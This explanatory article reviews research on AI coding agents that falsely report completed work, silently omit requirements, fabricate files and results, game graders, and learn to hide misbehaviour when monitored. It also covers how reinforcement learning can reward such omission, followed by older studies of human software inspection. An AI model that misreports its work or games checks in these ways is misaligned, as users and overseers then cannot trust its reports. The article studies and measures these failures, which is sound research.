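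The rise may also partly reflect a shift towards using agents on the command line. Misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes there and 20.36% in editors, and most of the command-line sessions came late in the period. Tang and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately. The share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

### Omissions nobody noticed

Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. This makes the episodes easier to verify, but it excludes every omission that the developer fixed without comment or never found.

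Some false reports are much easier to notice than others. A developer who reads that a button now works can click it and complain a minute later if it doesn't. The missing retry in the invoice program may not matter until a database write fails months later, and the company may never connect the lost invoice with the agent's report. Data based on complaints will therefore underrepresent silent omissions relative to failures that are easy to see.

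This also makes the trend harder to interpret, because complaints would fall if agents improved or if developers checked less of the work. The 22.58% is a share of known complaints, so it doesn't measure how many reports are false.

### What agents overstate

Yang and colleagues started with the misreporting cases that Tang and colleagues found in one of their two datasets, and kept only those in which the agent admitted its mistake after the user challenged it. The admission helps identify which claim was wrong, but requiring it excludes any mistake the agent denied. Yang and colleagues could classify 339 claims by comparing them with the records.

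| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It announced complete work with a required part missing | 110 | An agent added a dropdown to one form and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the page still used text boxes |
| It promised behaviour that the program lacked in some conditions | 71 | An agent raised a search's default limit from 100 to 20,000 results, but the page still asked for 100 |
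| It treated a step or partial check as proof that everything worked | 56 | A plugin started in a test with a mock, but hung when the user tried it |
| It misreported a number, action or check result | 45 | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| It credited work to the wrong place or version | 28 | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |
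| It gave an unsupported cause or an incorrect technical rule | 42 | An agent blamed one component for silent audio without ruling out others |

The top three rows, all forms of overstated success, account for 235 claims, or 69.3% of the total. (A few claims appear in more than one row.) The 110 claims in the top row are closest to silent omissions, because each concealed a missing part. The next row can also include dropped requirements. If the agent had promised that the invoice program handles failed writes, that claim would belong there.

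Dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3). Agents spent an average of 12.7 recorded minutes responding and running tools (median 5.6). Some of this effort went into completing or repairing the work, which the user would have needed even after an honest report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.9% in a sample from other sessions. Some of them were surely annoyed by the faulty software itself.

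### Checking a random sample of reports

To estimate the rate of false claims without relying on complaints, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They excluded any that were not clearly work reports, which left 435 reports. One researcher compared each report's claims with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the resulting labels.

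Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Among these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. This category is broader than overclaims, which the action record must contradict. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

Reading a random sample partly fixes the blind spot, because a false claim counts even if the user believed it. But the researchers were checking claims, and an omission may not produce a claim to check. If the agent reports that the invoice import is complete, a checker can compare that with the user's request and find that the retry is missing. If it reports only that it imported invoices and converted the amounts, every claim may be accurate and the missing retry won't count. The 37.24% is therefore not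 a rate of silent omissions, because it leaves out gaps that no claim covers and includes miscounts and faulty explanations unrelated to missing work.

The figure also covers only public projects whose developers agreed to publish their logs, and sessions whose results the developer abandoned may be missing. Yang and colleagues left claims unresolved when the records were insufficient, so they may have missed false claims in some reports. They present the figure as a description of the 435 reports, not as an estimate for all sessions.

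### How FaithDetector checks a claim

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the records. It receives the complete report, along with the conversation and tool results from before the report but nothing from afterwards. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the records and labels it faithful or unfaithful, giving the evidence and a reason. The types of false claim in the table above guide what it looks for.

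To check the claim that the invoice import is complete, a checker of this kind would look in the record for the imported files. It would find 180, while a listing of the source folder would show 240. For the claim that the tests pass, it would find a test run in which 88 passed and one was skipped. In one real report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the code used a "Load more" button.

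The researchers compared FaithDetector with a simpler method in which the same model could search the same records but was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both on 2,356 claims that they had already labelled. These counts follow from the precision and recall that they published:

| Result | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of about 484 | 421 | 289 |
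| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of about 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

For unfaithful claims, FaithDetector's precision (correct alarms out of all alarms) is 421/463, or 90.9%, and its recall is 421/484, or 87.0%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 88.9%.

The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.2%. Macro-F1, the plain average of the two scores, is 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simpler method.

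FaithDetector's macro-F1 of 93.06% measures how well it classifies individual claims. A report may contain many claims, so the percentage of reports it judges correctly may be different. FaithDetector missed about one in eight false claims, but half of the score comes from faithful claims, which are far more numerous and easier to classify.

The test scores FaithDetector against the researchers' own labels, which they acknowledge may share its errors. One disagreement was over a claim that installing some software had generated a particular file. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file, while FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. The score also covers only claims that the researchers could settle from the records. It doesn't cover anything the report never mentions, so a report could pass the check and still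 leave out the retry.

### Announcing success after a failure

In a test environment, researchers know what the finished result should look like, so they can discover a failure without waiting for a complaint. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses such environments to study "false success", where an agent reports success although the task has failed. Much of the data comes from tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated customer service requests. One airline agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of this.

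Of 9,876 runs with eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani classed 616 of the failures (36%) as false successes and 753 (44%) as honest failures, and the rest were unclear. False successes made up about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

The labels came from a program that searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" and for admissions such as "unable". The program did not check which action had failed. An agent that completed two of three changes and truthfully reported only those two could still be labeled a false success, although "silent omission" would describe the third change more accurately. When people checked 100 of the false-success labels, they agreed with 92.

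False successes accounted for just under half of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the result. Agents may be less likely to claim success when someone else can see the outcome. But only the telecom tasks let the customer check, they produced only 15 false successes, and Advani does not claim to have shown the cause.

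Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps such as email and shopping. The agent records its own result as "success" or "fail", so nobody has to interpret its wording. Agents had written "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result. These agents ran older models such as GPT-4o. Advani left out agents that write "success" every time they finish.

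Language models that judged the records were poor at recognising false success. Advani measured them with AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. The best of five judges scored 0.64 on tau2-bench, where guessing gives 0.5, and giving it the full task specification did not improve its score. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, and even rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that falsely announced success.

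A much simpler program that learned from word patterns scored about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of the runs it flagged were not false successes. It also transferred poorly between airline and retail tasks. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the judges and the simpler programs in about 20 to 25% of cases. A checker that relies on wording can therefore fail when the wording changes, and Advani recommends checking the system's actual state when the stakes are high.

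### Broken tools and missing files

An agent may also conceal that it could not do the work as requested. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with an obstacle such as a broken file reader or a document that didn't exist. They counted an agent as honest if it reported the obstacle or disclosed that it had used another source or made up the content.

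When the file reader was broken, agents failed to disclose the problem in 62.5% of tasks on average. In one case, an agent looking for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose. When agents had to download a document that didn't exist, they fabricated the file without disclosing it in 45% of tasks. GPT-5 often fabricated files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so it scored 0% on this measure.

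All of these models are now out of date, and Guo and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent could not complete them as asked. The rates don't apply to ordinary work, but the experiments with different instructions are still useful. Many tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Removing this requirement reduced undisclosed failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for two others. An agent may be more likely to leave out "I could not read the file" when the form has no room for it, so it makes sense to include a field for problems in a structured report.

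Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped. The DeepSeek model's rate fell from 63.8% to 25.0%, but the other two models still concealed the problem in 30% and 50% of cases. Asking for honest reports is worthwhile, but a user can't assume the agent has complied.

Pressure to give a favourable report can make agents more deceptive. *DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral instructions with instructions that applied this pressure, and found more deception under pressure in all three kinds of task. In one case, the instructions included a warning that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty. The agent understood the defect but used limited test results to overstate how much it had finished.

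### What developers measure

AI companies also look for false reports before and after they release a model, and they publish some of the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Each company chooses its own definitions and tasks, so a lower figure from one would not by itself show that its agents report more honestly.

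Other honesty measures in system cards can easily be confused with these. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. That finding concerns cases where the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model, asks the model to assert things it knows to be false. An agent that says an import is finished when 60 invoices are missing may have had no such instruction.

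Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. If a subagent wrongly reports that it imported its share of the invoices, the main agent may repeat this in good faith. This is another reason to collect the subagents' records.

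## Why training can reward omission over visible error

An agent that leaves the retry out of the invoice program and doesn't mention it may be doing what scored well in training. AI companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader (a set of tests, a person or another model) scores each result, and the training program makes whatever the agent did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader misses a gap, training rewards the agent for leaving it unmentioned, even if nobody intended that.

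Suppose the invoice import is a training task, and the grader's tests never make a database write fail. An agent that leaves out the retry then loses no points. An agent that tries to add one might make a mistake and save some invoices twice, which would fail a test that counts the entries and lower the agent's score.

### A small model of the incentive

The following model is only an illustration, and its values are invented. Let

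- q be the chance that the grader checks the requirement,
- L the reward the agent loses if the grader finds it missing,
- s the chance that an attempt succeeds,
- V the reward the agent loses when a failed attempt visibly breaks something,
- e the cost of trying, such as a penalty for long runs.

Leaving the requirement out costs qL on average, and trying costs e + (1 − s)V. Omission therefore pays when

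qL < e + (1 − s)V.

With L = 1, s = 0.6, V = 1 and e = 0.05, the agent's expected loss from attempting the requirement is 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. If the grader checks the requirement 20% of the time, the expected loss from silently omitting it is only 0.20. An agent that admits the omission shows the grader where to look, which raises q, the probability of a check, to 1.

| What the agent does | Average cost if q = 0.2 | Average cost if q = 0.6 |
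|---|---|---|
| Leaves the requirement out silently | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tries to meet it | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Leaves it out and admits it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Silence beats admission in both columns, so a developer might add a bonus for admitting a gap. At q = 0.2, the bonus has to exceed 0.80 before admission beats silence. But the agent then loses less than 0.20 by admitting the gap, which is also less than it loses by trying, so it does best to admit the gap without retrying. At q = 0.6, a bonus between 0.40 and 0.55 makes trying the best choice, admission the next best and silence the worst. A bonus can produce that order only if the agent already loses more by staying silent than by trying, so a bonus can't replace checking.

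A more capable agent has a higher s. At q = 0.2, trying scores better than omitting once s passes 0.85, so the same grader may encourage omission on hard tasks but not on easy ones. This analysis leaves out some possibilities, such as an agent that tries, fails and deletes the attempt before grading. The agent doesn't need to calculate any of this, because training favours whichever behaviour scores better on average.

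### Graders who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the human grader sees only part of the agent's work. In RLHF, people compare pairs of results, and the training program infers a reward from their choices.

In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The person sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally, skip it, or install it with a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Someone who rarely suspects a hidden failure will prefer a log that doesn't mention CUDA to one that shows an error, and training will then favour hiding errors. In simulations,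 agents switched between hiding errors and installing normally exactly where the theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues also proved a general result, and the argument is short. Call the value that a person would infer from the log the apparent value. Averaged over an agent's runs,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

If the agent that looks best is not the agent that is best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best agent. People must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call the reduced underestimation "overjustification", where the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, for instance by filling the log with details that nobody wants.

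The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and it doesn't give the size of the effect. It also leaves out anything the agent tells the person, such as a work report, which gives the agent another way to raise its apparent value.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared how accurately human evaluators judged a model's work before and after ordinary RLHF. On a programming task, the models learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed every test the evaluators designed. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people check for. This fits the theory well, although the models are now old.

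Halstead and Westover suggest a similar cause for false statements by OpenAI's o-series models, which include o3. In one stage of training, a reward model scored answers against OpenAI's written rules without seeing the reasoning behind them. It couldn't always detect when a model had lied about how it reached an answer, so training may have encouraged such lies. This cause is a hypothesis, but the behaviour itself has better support. In test environments built to study it, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research found that o3, along with models from Google and Anthropic, sometimes withheld or distorted information relevant to the task. These tests don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

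### Paying for a claim that nobody checks

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a comparison much like the one in the incentive model. They trained small models to judge whether a program had a bug. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which the grader checked by running the program. It could also answer "correct", which the grader always rewarded without checking, even when the program had a bug.

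Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a working counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that work. Looking for the bug earns pr on average, so the model should stay honest when pr is greater than b. One model's counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time before this training, so by this rule r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

Bottman and Oblomkov's seven set-ups also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-total bluffing, though some moved towards it before recovering. Below 1, runs usually collapsed into bluffing unless the model improved quickly enough. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four control runs, the grader rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. All four collapsed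 because getting better at the puzzles did not increase the model's reward.

The training method also makes a collapse hard to reverse. It generates eight answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight are the same bluff, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. The same could happen with the invoice import if every attempt in a group leaves out the retry. Even if the grader checks for the retry, training has no better attempt to reinforce.

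Even after the bluffing models became far less honest on the easier logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still extract the right answer from their internal activity, so they had not simply lost that information.

### What the model expects the grader to reward

A model that does what its user wants is hard to tell from one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes about its grader.

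Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, one set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

The researchers did this with an early and a late version of o3, both from a training run that aimed at capability and had no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In one transcript, the late version reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests. It made the promise, broke it and didn't tell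 the user.

A test about falsifying reports gave a similar result. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the effect came from the invented beliefs about honesty lowering the rate. Later versions might also be better at absorbing documents, although Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found none sufficient. They also tested preferences about coding style, where the growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Their experiment is good evidence that some dishonesty depends on what a model expects the grader to reward, but it doesn't show that released models leave work out for this reason.

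### Skipping the parts most likely to fail

The closest match to the incentive model is one researcher's experience with agents. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes long, hard projects that he gave mainly to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents often stopped early and presented the work as finished. They tended to skip the parts that were harder, easier to get wrong and difficult for a program to check. He calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking".

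In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a project to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most functions, but the project still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

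He tentatively guesses that training on tasks that are hard to check rewarded agents for silently skipping parts where they might clearly fail. Training may also have rewarded finishing early, for example by penalizing length. His other guess, about the conversion, is that if training punished agents for editing tests to stop them from weakening those tests, an agent might leave out any change that requires a test edit, even when the task calls for it.

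These are one person's observations on unusually difficult tasks, and he did not train any models to test his guesses. He also thought it about 70% likely that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on work like his.

### A rival explanation

Agents might report unfinished work as finished even if no grader ever rewarded them for it. In training, an agent that works through a task and passes the tests usually ends with a statement such as "all files processed". If the work and the claim almost always occur together, training doesn't teach the model to make the claim only when the work is done. The model may instead learn to end every report this way, even when it has stopped halfway.

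Part of the bug-finding experiment supports this idea. "Correct" was the right answer for half of the programs, and rewarding it there also made the model more likely to give it for buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov include this pull in a fuller version of their condition:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate on the programs where the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the pull from the correct programs. In the one run with only buggy programs, where κ is zero, honesty rose from the start instead of dipping first. In the same way, truthfully reporting "done" on a thousand finished tasks could make an agent more likely to report it on an unfinished one.

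Incentives and habit would lead to different behavior. If incentives are the cause, agents should mainly skip work that could visibly fail, and should behave differently when they expect a different grader. The o3 experiment and Greenblatt's observations support this. If habit is the cause, false claims should also appear where attempting the work carries no risk. Opening a file almost never breaks anything, yet agents in OverclaimBench left files unopened and claimed to have read them. They could have skipped the files to save a little effort and made the claims out of habit. Both causes may be at work, and telling them apart would require training otherwise identical models with and without a reward for false reports.

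### Rewarding honest admission

Training on impossible tasks can reward an agent for admitting failure without encouraging it to avoid work. If a required file doesn't exist, no honest attempt can succeed, so the grader can safely reward an agent that reports the problem. Such tasks should also help if agents claim completion out of habit, because the correct report is that the work wasn't done.

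The agent might then start reporting obstacles on tasks it could have completed. Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics set-up shows how this can happen, with "I don't know" as the unchecked answer. The model was initially right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so by their rule the reward for "I don't know" should be less than about 0.70 times the reward for a right answer. When it was too high, the model answered at most a fifth of the problems. Greenblatt has seen a similar fault in released models, which often claimed that a difficult result was impossible when it probably wasn't.

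Rewarding honest work too heavily can also cause errors. When the ratio pr/b was 3, two models that had learned to find bugs called about half of the correct programs buggy. This did not happen at a ratio of 2. Bottman and Oblomkov had more success when they started with a high reward and lowered it once the model had improved. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept honesty at 67% or more in three runs with a final ratio of 0.92. Models trained at that ratio from the start were at most 47% honest. Both results come from small models on narrow tasks.

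It is also hard to tell whether such training has worked, because the result depends on what counts as dishonest. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the rate of covert actions on an impossible coding task fell from 57% to 2.1% when the evaluators adopted a stricter definition of deception.

### Item-by-item rubrics

A rubric lists the requirements and scores each one separately. In the incentive model, the rubric raises q to nearly 1 for everything on the list, so the agent loses about 1.00 if it leaves out the retry and 0.45 if it attempts it. The rubric can also lower V, because the agent can fail at one item and still get credit for the rest.

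A requirement missing from the rubric still has a q of zero. If the agent can see the rubric, it may also do less of the work the rubric doesn't cover. In the component-library experiment by Ma and colleagues, all three Claude runs without access to the hidden tests included their own tests and a file needed to publish the library, but none of the six runs with access included either.

Agents can also learn to appear to satisfy a rubric without meeting it. In an example from OpenAI, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. Yang and colleagues describe how Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what tools would return, raised its scores by echoing the grading criteria and adding assurances of success, without becoming more accurate. Another system, SALMON, added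 praise of its own answers until its developers wrote a rule against it. These tactics don't always work. In one test with a version of GPT-4 as the judge, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

### Letting the grader see the action record

A grader that reads the action record can reject a false claim of completion. Reading the record directly addresses the problem Lang and colleagues describe. If people see everything that happened, their comparisons contain enough information to recover the reward they have in mind, at least under the theory's assumptions.

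FaithDetector, Yang and colleagues' program for checking reports, could serve as such a grader, but they tested it only as a detector, not in training. It misses some false claims and any gap the report doesn't mention, so training against it could favour both.

Monitoring a model more closely can also teach it to hide misbehavior. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o monitored another model's written reasoning during training. The monitored model sometimes ended programs early and reported success, or created the expected files but left them empty. According to the article's headline, punishment "just makes it hide better". A record of an agent's actions should be harder to manipulate than written reasoning if a separate program keeps the record, but the agent could still run commands just to make the record look thorough.

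When a grader can't see everything, training can try to account for what the grader missed. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulations, using the simulated grader's exact beliefs about what might be hidden from the log. Three produced the best behaviour, although the researchers attributed one of these to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the grader's choices didn't contain enough information to rule that out. Real graders' beliefs would also be much harder to specify.

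### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove the penalty for admitting a gap. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer, so an agent that left out the retry could admit it without losing reward.

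OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

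In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which became less accurate when scored by a stronger grader. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed nearly every violation. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent false account. The experiments were small, and OpenAI calls them a proof of concept.

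Confessions don't remove the reward for leaving work out, and they help a user only if somebody asks for one and reads it. If a developer lowered the main score whenever a model confessed, the incentive to stay silent would return. Smyth and colleagues still found misleading accounts in most incomplete reviews by 2026 models, although it isn't public which of those models, if any, had confession training.

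Most of the failed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were unclear or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. The model writes the list of instructions itself, so a requirement it overlooked will probably be missing from the list too.

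## Inspecting work against its requirements

Someone other than the agent has to compare the finished work with the original requirements. Programmers checked each other's work this way long before agents wrote code, because people leave things out too. Researchers have studied how often people omit things and how many of the omissions a careful reader catches.

### Errors that survive into operation

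In *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) examined errors found only after software had gone into use. He worked at Boeing Aerospace and studied two military aircraft systems, one with about 500,000 instructions and the other with about 100,000. For each system, he read the handwritten reports on the 100 most recent errors and sorted the errors into categories he made up as he went along, because he wasn't sure existing categories would suit errors of this kind.

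The largest category, with 60 of the 200 errors, was omitted logic, where code that should have been there was missing. The next largest, with 23, was failure to reset data, as when a program changes a value for one calculation and doesn't restore it before the next.

Omitted logic accounts for only 60 of the 200 errors (30%), although Glass concludes that it dominates. The true share of omissions may be higher, because three other categories also nearly always involve missing code: failure to reset data, conditions that are too simple (11 errors), and data with no starting value (5). Glass could count an error in more than one category, so some of these are probably among the 60 already. If none of them are, omissions total 99, or about half.

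Glass looked only at errors that had survived, so he couldn't tell whether omissions survive more often than other faults. The sorting also depended on one person's reading of the reports. Still, the missing retry in the invoice program could easily last this long. Glass's explanation is that the programmers couldn't keep every interaction in mind, so they wrote programs that were simpler than the problems they had to solve. The cause given in one of the reports was "insufficient brain power applied during design".

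In a later survey, *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, Perry and Stieg (1992) asked developers at AT&T about faults reported during testing of a system of over a million lines. Coding faults made up 18.2% of the reports, design faults 10.6% and requirements faults 4.9%. Most of the rest were duplicates, false alarms and problems with the tests themselves. Requirements and design faults kept appearing in every phase of testing, which Perry and Stieg blame on imprecise and incomplete documents for programmers to work from. The developers answered from memory, up to nine months after fixing the faults, and nobody could check their answers.

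### Where an omission enters the work

*Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes coding, design and requirements omissions. In the invoice import, the missing retry is a coding omission if the agent planned a retry but never wrote it. It is a design omission if the company asked for a retry but the agent's plan didn't include one. The company never wrote down the rule that each duplicated invoice should go in only once, so that is a requirements omission.

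A reviewer finds a coding omission by comparing the code with the plan, and a design omission by comparing the plan with the requirements. For a requirements omission, there is no further document to check, so the reviewer has to find out what the company actually needs. Wayne, in *Modeling Missing Requirements*, similarly distinguishes implementation errors, such as forgetting the case of an empty list, from specification errors, such as never deciding what happens when someone loads the same record twice. The second example is almost exactly the company's problem with duplicates. Wayne thinks specification errors can be harder to find than implementation errors.

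Inspection researchers also record whether each finding is something missing or something incorrect. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta use four categories for omissions: missing functionality, performance, environment and interface. Four more cover ambiguous information, inconsistent information, incorrect or unnecessary information, and information in the wrong section. Categories like these let a team see how many of its findings are omissions. If it reports twenty incorrect items and nothing missing, it has reason to read the work again.

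### How a software inspection works

Fagan described the formal inspection of software in 1976. Porter and Votta's version, modelled on practice at AT&T, has three steps:

1. Each reviewer reads the document alone, for up to two hours, and fills in a form for every suspected fault, giving the page, the line and a description.
2. The team meets. One member, called the reader, paraphrases the document requirement by requirement while the others raise what they found. Another member, the recorder, keeps a single master list.
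3. The authors of the document get the list and repair the faults.

The form suits errors better than omissions. A missing retry has no line number, so whoever reports it has to cite the requirement instead.

The meeting contributes less than one would expect. When Porter and Votta ran inspections with professional developers, the meetings turned up 5.0% of the known faults for the first time but left out 6.7% that a reviewer had already found. They suggest that the others may have talked the reviewer out of a finding, or that the reviewer could no longer reconstruct it. A team that inspects an agent's work should therefore keep each reviewer's list as well as the master list.

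### Checklists and scenarios

A reviewer can read the work relying only on experience, or with a checklist of questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) thought that both methods leave too much to the reviewers, who all look for every kind of fault without a procedure for finding any of them. They wrote "scenarios", step-by-step procedures each for finding one class of fault. One reviewer in each team looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

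They tried all three methods with 48 graduate students in teams of three. The teams inspected the requirements for a water-level monitor (24 pages, 42 known faults) and for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). The researchers had planted none of the faults. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. These are the average shares of the known faults that teams found:

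| Readers | Document | Unguided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students | Cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals | Water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals | Cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best in every row, and checklists did no better than unguided reading. But each figure for the professionals is the average of only two inspections. Teams that used scenarios in the first round had to keep using them in the second, so the researchers couldn't rule out that these teams were simply better. Even with scenarios, three professionals together missed more than half of the faults.

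The table doesn't separate omissions from other faults, and the best evidence on whether scenarios help reviewers find omissions is indirect. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) reports that students using scenarios found more of the faults that the scenarios targeted, while all three methods did about equally well on the rest. Missing functions were among the targets, so a procedure aimed at omissions probably helps reviewers find them, just as asking people what was missing from a chart did. But reviewers can't expect the procedure to help with other faults, and Porter and Votta estimate that their scenarios addressed less than half of the faults.

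### Reading from a perspective

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the viewpoint of someone who will have to work with the document and does a task from that viewpoint. The reviewer acting as a user describes how people will use the system, the one acting as a tester writes test cases, and the one acting as a designer sketches the program's structure. A reviewer who has to build something from the document is more likely to get stuck where a piece is missing than one who only reads it.

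Basili and colleagues (1996) tested this on professional developers at NASA, with 12 in a pilot and 13 in the main experiment. The developers read requirements for a cash machine and a parking garage, about 16 pages each, and two 27-page documents on flight dynamics from NASA's own work. Individuals who used a perspective found significantly more faults in the general documents but not in the NASA ones. Teams that used perspectives did better on both kinds of document, although the teams were simulated and their members never met. More experienced developers did no better than the others.

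Shape of Code's *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015) calls this probably the most widely cited paper on the subject. In the paper's experiment, the developers always used their usual technique first and learned the perspectives afterwards, since they could not have unlearned them for the second half. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice.

### Replications with weaker results

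Regnell and colleagues summarise the experiments that followed. Leaving out one that only compared two versions of perspective-based reading, the record looks like this:

| Experiment | Readers | Comparison | Did the new method find more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48, academic | Scenarios against unguided and checklist | Yes |
| Bari, 1997 | 30, academic | Scenarios against unguided and checklist | No |
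| Strathclyde, 1998 | 50, academic | Scenarios against checklist | In one document of two |
| Linköping, 1998 | 24, academic | Scenarios against checklist | No |
| Lucent, 1998 | 18, industrial | Scenarios against unguided and checklist | Yes |
| NASA, 1996 | 25, industrial | Perspectives against unguided | Yes, but for individuals only in the general documents |
| Kaiserslautern, 1997 | 51, academic | Perspectives against unguided | Yes |
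| Maryland, 1998 | 66, academic | Perspectives against unguided | Yes, except among the most experienced |

The two experiments that found a clear advantage for scenarios took place in the United States, and the three that found no clear advantage took place in Europe. Hayes (1999) analysed all five together and noticed that the American readers knew the notation in the documents better and that cruise control was more common in American cars. Hayes couldn't use the data to test whether either difference explained the results, but the second explanation fits the consumer research on expertise and omissions.

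Regnell and colleagues then tested the assumption that readers with different perspectives find different faults. Thirty master's students read the cash machine and parking garage documents, ten from each perspective. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many faults they found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. A simulation indicated that 30 people were enough to detect fairly small differences. If perspectives do help, it may be because each reader has to do something with the document, and a team may gain little from having one reader for each perspective.

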